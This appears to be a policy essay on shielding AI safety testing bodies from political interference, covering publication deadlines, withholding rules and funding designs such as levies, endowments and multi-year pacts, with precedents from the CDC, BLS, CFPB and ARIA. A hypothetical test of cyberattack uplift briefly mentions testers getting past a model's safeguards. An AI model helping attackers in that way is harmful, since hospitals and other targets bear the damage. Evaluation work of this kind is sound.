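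The next Trump administration went further. In January 2025 the health department ordered a pause in its agencies' public communications, and the journal missed an issue for the first time. A new government may reasonably want a few days to organise its press office, but CBS News' *Trump officials exerting unprecedented control over CDC scientific journal* reports that officials kept holding back three finished studies of bird flu, including one about dairy workers' cats, as the pause began to lift. The officials also ordered research on the health risks of wildfires, days after Trump had criticised California's Democratic governor over the state's fires, and federal scientists scrambled to find some.

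Most of CBS News's sources were unnamed health officials, and several said staff had complied because they feared for their jobs. One source, K. Fred Gingrich, who runs an association of cattle vets, spoke openly and confirmed that a study his group had worked on was complete and had been due to appear before the order. A government would normally be entitled to choose wildfires as a subject, but demanding an article within days leaves no time for new research, so the scientists can only look for existing results that fit.

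### The vaccine study

The clearest case came in spring 2026. A study scheduled for publication in the journal on March 19 found that the COVID-19 vaccine had roughly halved emergency visits and hospital admissions among healthy adults that winter. It had already passed the CDC's scientific review, according to CIDRAP's *CDC blocks publication of report showing COVID vaccine efficacy*. Jay Bhattacharya, the agency's acting director, delayed the study, and in April the health department confirmed that the journal would not publish it.

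The department objected to the researchers' method, which compared the test results of vaccinated and unvaccinated people who came to hospital with similar symptoms. Suppose 100 vaccinated patients test positive for COVID-19 and 900 test negative, while 200 unvaccinated patients test positive and 900 negative. The odds of a positive test are 1 to 9 for the vaccinated and 2 to 9 for the unvaccinated, so researchers would estimate that the vaccine halves the risk.

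*CDC blocks release of study on COVID vaccine effectiveness* (Stobbe, 2026) reports the department's argument that earlier infections, people's behaviour and differences in who seeks care can distort such results. These are real problems. For example, if unvaccinated people were more likely to have had a recent infection, their immunity would make the vaccine look weaker than it is. Natalie Dean, who specialises in analysing epidemics, accepted in a later commentary that the method has limitations, but CIDRAP's *Study suggests 2025-26 COVID vaccine cuts emergency, urgent care visits by half* quotes her as replying that scientists do not ignore them.

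Several facts count against the department's explanation. Officials did not say why the method was a particular problem in this study, and in March the journal had published a flu vaccine study that used the same method. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the CDC has long used it for several respiratory viruses. An agency that had lost confidence in a method would normally stop using it altogether. Bhattacharya may have sincerely doubted the result, but he could have published the study alongside a signed criticism and let readers judge both.

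The researchers took the study to a medical journal, *JAMA Network Open*, which published it on June 23. Stobbe's *COVID-19 vaccine study that was blocked from CDC journal is published elsewhere* (2026) gives the final estimates as 55% protection against hospital admission and 50% against emergency and urgent care visits. The intervention delayed publication by three months and probably drew extra attention to the finding. Engineers at an AI institute would find it much harder to publish a blocked report elsewhere, because it might rest on classified work or on a model that only they were allowed to examine.

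### What staff saw and did not report

GAO had looked for earlier cases of interference at the CDC and three other health bodies. None of the four could identify any formal internal complaint about political interference in science between 2010 and 2021. For *Scientific Integrity* (2022), GAO interviewed 16 employees at the CDC, NIH and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and opened a confidential hotline. Staff at all three agencies described incidents they had not reported.

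Some employees feared retaliation if they reported political interference, some did not know where to report it, and some assumed that their leaders already knew. A few people at the CDC and FDA believed that interference had caused findings to be altered or suppressed. NIH officials told GAO that they had no procedure for handling political interference because NIH had not experienced any, but an NIH employee described an apparent instance.

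GAO did not verify these accounts, and it interviewed too few people to show how common such incidents were. The interviews do show that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

GAO recommended that the agencies define political interference, write down how to report and investigate it, and train their staff. It also suggested telling employees about the legal protections for whistleblowers. The health department agreed, and the CDC adopted a policy in October 2024 that forbids interference in how the agency conducts and communicates science. But training was optional, and only 131 of the CDC's thousands of employees had taken it by March 2025, according to GAO.

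That policy was three months old when the bird flu studies stalled. The policy relies on an integrity officer inside the agency, but CBS News's sources said the acting director relayed the administration's orders. Staff in that position need someone outside the agency to complain to, such as the audit office.

### How statisticians release bad news

Governments have a strong interest in unemployment and inflation figures, so statistical agencies have developed stricter practices than the CDC's journal had. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics announces the dates of its monthly jobs reports well in advance. Politicians cannot quietly hold back bad figures, because traders and journalists expect the report at a set time.

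Early access to official statistics is short and restricted. The American president receives the jobs figures the afternoon or evening before publication. In June 2018, about an hour before their release, Trump, who already knew the figures, wrote online that he was looking forward to them, and traders acted on his message. A 2008 British order limits early access to 24 hours for most official figures and to people in named posts, which departments list. The Office for National Statistics went further in 2017 and stopped giving ministers routine early access to its own figures.

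These rules don't protect the head of the agency from being fired. On August 1, 2025, the bureau reported on schedule that American employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours Trump ordered the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, fired and called the figures rigged, without offering evidence. She had served about a year and a half of a four-year term, but the law let the president remove her early.

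The release rules still worked. The July figures were already public, and her deputy published the September report on time, with an even lower number. But a fixed release date cannot protect earlier choices, such as how many employers to survey or when to revise an old estimate. A commissioner who remembers the August 2025 dismissal may hesitate over those choices, so release rules work best together with protection from dismissal.

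### Publication rules for AI tests

A model test has no monthly calendar, so the clock has to start with the test itself. The law for a testing body could set these rules:

- **Deadline.** The body lists each test in a public register when it begins, under a code number if the model is still secret. It publishes a summary within 90 days of finishing.
- **Summary and annex.** The public summary names the model, the danger and the result. A restricted annex contains the details that would help an attacker or reveal a company's secrets.
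- **Directions.** Ministers may ask for a test, but only in writing, and the body publishes the request within 14 days. They may not tell it what to conclude.
- **Withholding.** Ministers may delay a summary only for a stated security reason. They must send that reason to a legislative committee within seven days, and the register shows the delay. The delay ends after 90 days unless they give reasons again.
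- **Equal treatment.** Domestic and foreign models of similar ability get the same tests, deadline and form of summary.
- **Complaints.** Staff may report pressure directly to the audit office, which publishes the number of complaints each year.

The experts GAO consulted in 2023 recommended that agencies disclose whenever a political official stops, delays or changes a normal process, which is close to the rule on directions. They also warned that disclosure adds paperwork and may make officials less frank, so the rule should cover instructions but not ordinary conversations. GAO reported these ideas without endorsing them or measuring how well they work.

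Under the withholding rule, the officials who told the US centre to stop its public reports in June 2026 would have needed a separate reason for each report. The committee's senior opposition member should receive the reasons at the same time as its chair, since the chair may belong to the government's party. The committee could count the interventions but not judge whether they were justified if it received only notices without reasons, like those Australian ministers give when they block research grants.

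Officials could still evade the rules by moving everything awkward into the annex. President Obama's 2009 order on classification forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment, but outsiders cannot check whether officials obey it. Some committee members therefore need security clearance to compare the annex with the summary.

### A model that helps attackers

Suppose a testing body asks 40 people with basic computer skills to break into a copy of a hospital's network. Half of them work alone, and two of those 20 succeed. The other half use an unreleased American model, and 11 succeed. The testers finish on March 1 and conclude that the model gives real help with cyberattacks.

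| Date | What happens | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The testers send out the full results | The developer, the national cybersecurity agency and a short list of ministers |
| March 31 | The developer's time to correct errors and identify trade secrets runs out | The testers, who keep its requests on file |
| April 20 | A retest with 20 new people, after the developer has strengthened the safeguards, gives four successes | Everyone who received the first results |
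| May 29 | The summary is final | The developer and the listed ministers, 24 hours early |
| May 30 | The body publishes the summary | The public; cleared committee members also get the annex |

Ministers learn of the danger on the first day, much sooner than they would learn a jobs figure, because they may have to warn hospitals. But they see the final wording only the day before publication, which leaves little time to bargain over it. The summary gives the results as 11 out of 20 before the repair and four after it. The annex explains how the testers got past the safeguards and which weaknesses in the network the model exploited.

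If a minister objects on May 20 that the summary would upset a trade negotiation, publication goes ahead because that is not a security reason. If the cybersecurity agency instead finds that criminals are using the same technique and hospitals need four more weeks to install a fix, the minister can delay the summary until June 27. The committee sees the evidence, and the register shows that a report is late and who delayed it.

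A Chinese model with the same score would get the same summary on the same timetable. If it were an open-weight model like GLM-5.2, a retest would be little use, and the body could publish early to give hospitals more time to prepare.

### Attackers, secrets and access

Criminals can learn from even a short summary that a certain model is worth trying. Software security researchers have faced this problem for decades. Many tell the maker about a flaw, wait a fixed period, often 90 days, and then publish. They adopted deadlines because some makers left flaws unrepaired for as long as nobody else knew about them. An AI developer, or a government that wanted to protect a national champion, could also be tempted to leave a flaw unrepaired while it was secret.

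The comparison with software flaws is imperfect, because a company can often repair a flaw completely, whereas a model's abilities may be hard to remove. The withholding rule exists for findings that may be dangerous even in one sentence, such as that a simple trick defeats the safeguards of every leading model. Attackers would learn much less from most summaries, since they can try a public model themselves, but the summaries would help a hospital that lacks the time and staff to test every model its suppliers use.

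Trade secrets are easier to handle if the testers and the company agree before the test on what counts as one. The model's design, training data and release date can stay in the confidential annex. The company should not be able to classify its model's score as a secret, because then it could hide any bad result.

The testers could also lose access to models under these rules, because a company that expects a bad score may refuse to take part if it knows the results will be published. A testing body without legal power to demand models could list such refusals in the same public register. A hospital choosing between two models could then see that one developer had allowed a test and the other had refused.

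## Secure funding and protection from closure

A testing body with an independent board and fixed publication dates will still close if it can't pay its staff. Someone can cut off the money under every funding method, but the methods differ in who can do this and whether they have to do it in public.

| Method | Who has to act to take the money away | How openly |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly vote | Legislators, who only have to leave the sum out | Often one line in a long spending bill |
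| Forward funding | Both houses and the president, by passing a law | A recorded vote |
| Multi-year agreement | The legislature in any year's budget, or the government at renewal | A visible break with a published promise |
| Fee or levy | The legislature, by repealing it, or nobody, if it has an expiry date | Repeal takes a vote, expiry does not |
| Draw on another public body | The legislature, by lowering the limit, or the official who has to request the money | A missing request may go unnoticed |
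| Trust fund | The legislature, by diverting the balance | Normally a recorded vote |
| Endowment | The legislature, by taking the assets, or the trustees, by overspending | Taking the assets needs a law |
| Several governments | Each government, for its own share | The other funders notice at once |

Yearly votes are the weakest way to fund a safety body, because opponents can cut off its money simply by preventing a vote. Even after legislators approve the money, the body may not receive it. In late August 2025 President Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid. The aid was due to expire on September 30, before Congress's 45 days to consider the request ran out, so it could lapse without a vote. The Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding $4 billion of it while a lawsuit continued. A law can prevent this by making the whole year's money payable on the first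 day of the year and letting the body keep whatever it has not spent.

With forward funding, opponents must pass a law to take the money back, though in 2025 Congress did so in less than two months. A multi-year agreement gives politicians fewer chances to apply pressure. Austria funds eleven research bodies under agreements that run for the three years of its research pact, according to Parlament Österreich's *Österreichischer Forschungs- und Technologiebericht 2026* (2026). But Austrian parliaments can last five years, so any government that serves a full term negotiates at least one renewal, and a body that has annoyed ministers will face pressure then.

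### Drawing on the central bank

In 2010 Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders, and tried to free its funding from yearly votes. The bureau's director decides how much money it needs, up to a legal limit, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, provides it. A lenders' association argued that this broke the constitutional rule that public money may be spent only under an appropriation made by law. The Supreme Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two in May 2024, holding that a law satisfies the rule if it names the source of the money and its purposes. Congress can therefore fund an agency without voting on its budget every year.

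Congress can also lower the limit. In July 2025, a large tax and spending law cut it from 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, to 6.5%. The Senate passed the law by 51 votes to 50 under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority.

The administration then tried to cut off the bureau's funding without a vote. The Federal Reserve funds the bureau only when the bureau's head requests money, and the acting head, Russell Vought, was also Trump's budget director. The law lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". Cooley's *Judge Rules CFPB's Refusal to Request Funding Violates Preliminary Injunction* describes a November 2025 opinion in which the Justice Department interpreted "earnings" as profits. The Federal Reserve had been losing money since September 2022, so under this interpretation the bureau had nothing to draw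 on.

The opinion had some basis, since "earnings" often means profits in business. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) defends it and argues that the opposite reading creates its own constitutional problem. But Judge Amy Berman Jackson pointed out, in a ruling quoted by Banking Dive, that the bureau had kept drawing money through three years of Fed losses. On December 30, 2025, she found that the lapse in funding "was manufactured by the defendants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Admin Must Seek CFPB Funds From Fed, Judge Rules*. Ten days later, Vought told her he had requested the money, PYMNTS reported.

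Two more judges have since ruled against the administration. One called its plans a "transparent attempt" to close the agency (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds*, 2026). The latest decision came in September (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026).

The bureau's funding therefore survived in court, but only because a staff union and outside groups sued. Congress had protected the bureau from yearly funding votes but left one official, whom the president could choose, in control of the money. A testing body could avoid this if the law fixed the sum and the payment date, so that no official had to request the money.

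Both parties now want to settle the CFPB's funding and powers by statute. All 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee back a bill to restore and secure its funding (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). House Republicans, who think administrative cutbacks are too easy to reverse, asked Vought in July how to write permanent limits on the agency into law (Berry, 2026, *Republicans ask CFPB's Vought how to curb agency's power*).

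### Germany's two sets of paymasters

Germany's federal government and its 16 states jointly fund the country's main research organisations, including the Max Planck Society and the German Research Foundation. Since 2005 they have made a series of pacts with these organisations. The current one, Bund und Länder's *Pakt für Forschung und Innovation IV in den Jahren 2021-2030* (2024), provides for a 3% annual rise in funding until 2030.

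The promise is legally weak because the two levels of government only "strive" for the rise, which depends on yearly budget talks and on how much money their parliaments approve. The parliaments may never have approved the promise itself, because governments often make such agreements without them, according to the German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2019).

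The politics make the promise harder to break than its wording suggests. The federal government and the states each pay a fixed share, which for the Max Planck Society is half. If a federal minister angry with the society wanted to cut €50 million and the shares stayed fixed, the states' matching €50 million would go too. State governments run by other parties would see institutes in their own cities lose twice what the minister saved. The minister would also have to deal with those governments in the joint science conference, where science and finance ministers from both levels meet. The federal government has 16 votes there and each state has one. A document from Landtag NRW, a state parliament, gives the threshold for decisions as 29 votes, so any four states could block a decision to lower the promised rise. Governments have been revising the conference's rules this year, according to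 Senat der Freien Hansestadt Bremen's *Änderung des GWK-Abkommens* (2026).

For 2025, the conference applied the promised 3% rise to the 96 institutes of the Leibniz Association, which received almost €1.45 billion (GWK, 2024). But even if everyone keeps to the agreement, a budget with a fixed rise can lose value to inflation. German consumer prices rose by 6.9% in 2022 and 5.9% in 2023, so a budget that grew by 3% a year bought about 6% less at the end of those two years.

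Joint funding can also give one member the power to close the whole body. The German states share a secretariat for their education ministers, and under the old agreement it had to be wound up if any state left. Lower Saxony decided to leave in 2004 (Schmidt 2005, *Die Zukunft der Kultusministerkonferenz nach Niedersachsens Kündigung*). The states did not draft a better rule until 2024 (Senat der Freien Hansestadt Bremen 2024). If one state leaves, the others now have a year to agree on how to continue and who pays. If they cannot agree, the arrangement still ends.

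An AI testing body that four countries funded equally would need a rule requiring a year's notice before any of them left. If the body cost $80 million a year and one country left, the other three would have to raise their payments from $20 million to about $27 million each, or accept a budget of $60 million. The notice would at least give the testers time to finish work they had started.

### Finding $80 million a year

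A single country would need a $2 billion endowment, paying out 4% a year, to fund a body of that size, which is roughly the scale of UK AISI. That is 25 times the body's annual budget and 200 times what Congress gives the US centre each year. Britain's Hodge review suggested a £250 million endowment for Arts Council England, which would produce only £10 million a year at the same rate.

Once the money is in the endowment, a minister can't threaten next year's budget. But if markets fell by a fifth, a 4% payout would drop from $80 million to $64 million. A fund that tracked the American stock market would also own shares in several companies whose models the body tests. And voters can fairly object to giving any institution 25 years of funding before they know whether it works well.

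A levy on AI companies is much easier to start. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of November 2. That is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so a levy of about 0.12% on Anthropic alone would raise the full $80 million. If the whole industry paid, the rate would be lower.

A levy set at a fixed percentage is unreliable because revenue in this industry changes so fast. A year earlier Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, and the same levy would have brought in $5.6 million a year. That would have left the testers with almost nothing in 2025, yet by 2027 the same percentage could give them more than they can sensibly spend. It is better for the law to fix the total and divide the bill among the companies by revenue.

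Fixing the total also reduces the more serious danger, which is that the testers come to depend on the companies they test. Under a flat 0.1% levy, a damning report that cost Anthropic a tenth of its sales would also cost the testers $6.8 million. Nobody would have to threaten them. If the total is fixed, the bill simply shifts towards the company's rivals. Other rules would help too:

- The tax authority collects the levy and pays it into a trust fund, so that no company can hold back a payment during an argument about a report.
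- No company pays more than a quarter of the total, and general taxation covers any shortfall.
- Companies owe the levy whether or not the body tests their models that year. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the banks' own products and could take their business elsewhere.
- The levy has no expiry date, or one that falls in a different year from a general election.

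Companies would still have a reason to lobby over the total. Drug makers have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and the agency negotiates with them over its performance targets before Congress renews the fees every five years. An AI body would be safer if its board proposed the total, the legislature's audit office checked it, and the companies took no part in the negotiations. A small charge on large business customers of AI models would avoid most of this problem, much as the US fee on insured people does for medical research.

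A mixture of treasury funding, a levy and a reserve is probably the best choice. The treasury could pay $40 million a year automatically and a levy could supply the other $40 million, with a reserve of $80 million in the trust fund. If a hostile legislature cancelled the treasury's half, the reserve would cover the gap for two years. Opponents could still take the reserve or repeal the levy, but they would have to pass a law to do either.

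### ARIA's ten years

Britain has tried to protect a public body from closure by law. The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* created ARIA, which funds ambitious research with a high risk of failure. Ministers cannot use the act to dissolve ARIA until ten years after it became law on February 24, 2022. After that, a minister can dissolve ARIA by regulations, which are quicker to pass than a new act, but must consult ARIA and then get both Houses of Parliament to approve.

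The clause gives long projects time to succeed or fail before a disappointed minister can act. ARIA's separate legal existence also meant that it did not have to close along with the departments responsible for funding it. The business department that was supposed to fund ARIA closed in 2023, and DSIT, which took over, closed in July 2026.

But the clause does not cover funding. Under section 4 a minister "may make grants" to ARIA, with no minimum, and may attach conditions, including repayment. The act's explanatory notes describe the funding as an ordinary grant from the department's budget. ARIA began with at least £800 million over four years, according to Marks & Clerk's *UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gets the green light*. A minister could set ARIA's next budget at zero without breaking the ten-year rule. ARIA would then still exist in law but have no income, much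 like the Office of Technology Assessment since 1995.

The minister also appoints ARIA's chair and can remove its outside board members on any grounds the minister "considers appropriate". Parliament can repeal the whole act at any time.

A law for UK AISI could copy the ten-year bar and add a duty to pay at least £60 million a year, adjusted for inflation. A later Parliament could repeal that law as well, but a minister could no longer cut funding below that amount by signing a smaller grant letter.

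### How often American agencies close

US government agencies often close, although many people assume that agencies are permanent. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) used the US government's official manual, which lists agencies and the dates they ended, to identify 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Of these, 251 had closed by the end of 1997. The paper gives the share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%.

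Lewis counted an agency as closed if its name, place and functions all changed, even if most of its staff carried on. He did not count an agency that only changed its name or moved intact to another department. The government seldom gives up a task altogether, so many of these closures were reorganisations. A reorganisation can still end a testing body's independence, even if its engineers keep their jobs.

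Lewis estimated that an agency's risk of closing in any given year was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. The risk was 236% higher if one party had controlled the presidency and Congress when the agency was created and the other party now controlled both. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to close as those created by executive decision.

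Suppose an agency normally has a 4% chance of closing each year, which gives it an 85% chance of surviving a four-year presidency. Under a president from the other party, its yearly risk would rise to 6.7% and its chance of surviving the four years would fall to 76%. After a complete change of party control, its chance of surviving them would be 56%. Both AI institutes were created by executive decision, so they are in the group more likely to be closed.

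Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, asked whether agencies with legal protection from the president last longer. He used almost the same data and compared agencies with and without each protection, while allowing for their size, their type of work and whether one party controlled the government when they began. They do last longer, though the protections vary a great deal:

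| Protection | Estimated effect on surviving 50 years |
|---|---|
| Created by a law | 20 to 30 percentage points more likely |
| Exempt from ordinary White House budget review | Close to 60%, against 20% |
| Party balance among its leaders | More than twice as likely |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | About 35%, against 25% |

The result for fixed terms is statistically weak. Boards and commissions without protections of this kind closed sooner than agencies with a single head. Lewis found no evidence that agencies funded by their own sales lasted longer than others, but sales income differs from a compulsory levy, so this finding is of little use in judging whether a levy would protect an AI safety body.

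An American agency normally sends its budget request to the president's budget office, which can reduce it before Congress sees it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is one of the few agencies with special authority to bypass this process. A rule requiring an AI testing body to send its request to the legislature and the budget office on the same day would cost nothing and would let legislators see what the president had cut.

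These results may overstate how well the protections work. Congress probably gives the strongest ones to agencies it already values and would keep anyway. Only 39 agencies had the budget exemption, and the Office of Technology Assessment was among them. Lewis left out research institutions, and his data stop in 1997, long before the Supreme Court weakened protection from dismissal. Governments can also treat a predecessor's safeguards as a reason to reorganise. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which follows Swedish agencies from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often reorganise agencies to remove controls left by earlier governments.

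### Friends in both parties and abroad

Legal protection is weaker still in countries such as Britain, where a new majority can usually change any law it dislikes. Lewis cites the political scientists Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell, who argue that politicians in such systems instead protect a policy by spreading its benefits widely and organising the people who use it.

A testing body could start by building support among its users. It might reserve a tenth of its budget, $8 million, for tests requested by opposition legislators, regional governments and public hospitals. At $500,000 each, that would pay for 16 tests a year. The board would need the power to refuse a request designed to embarrass one company, but even a legislator whose request was refused would know what the body does. Most members of Congress had no such connection to the Office of Technology Assessment.

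A body this small would find it harder to build political support by spreading across regions. If it had 200 staff and opened offices in five cities, each would have 40 jobs, and few legislators would defy their party to protect 40 jobs. It could instead give $1 million a year to each of 20 universities to develop tests, which would create supporters in 20 places for a quarter of its budget. The drawback is security, since not all 20 campuses could handle classified work or unreleased models. This support is worth having, although local stations could not save public broadcasting's funding in 2025.

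Partner institutes abroad can make closing a safety body a less effective way for a government to bury its findings, even though they have no vote on the closure. Some institutes already test models together and share software. Two partners could agree to hold copies of each other's test tasks, scores and finished summaries, and to publish the summaries if either closed. A partner could also repeat tests on any downloadable model.

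The partner institute could not easily take over the rest. Developers give a particular institute access to their unreleased models under an agreement with that institute, and secrecy laws would stop the American engineers from sending classified results to London. Washington could also ask developers to withhold new models from the partner, as it did with UK AISI. The two governments would have to sign the agreement on copying records while both still wanted their institutes to succeed, because a government about to close its institute has no reason to let the records leave the country.
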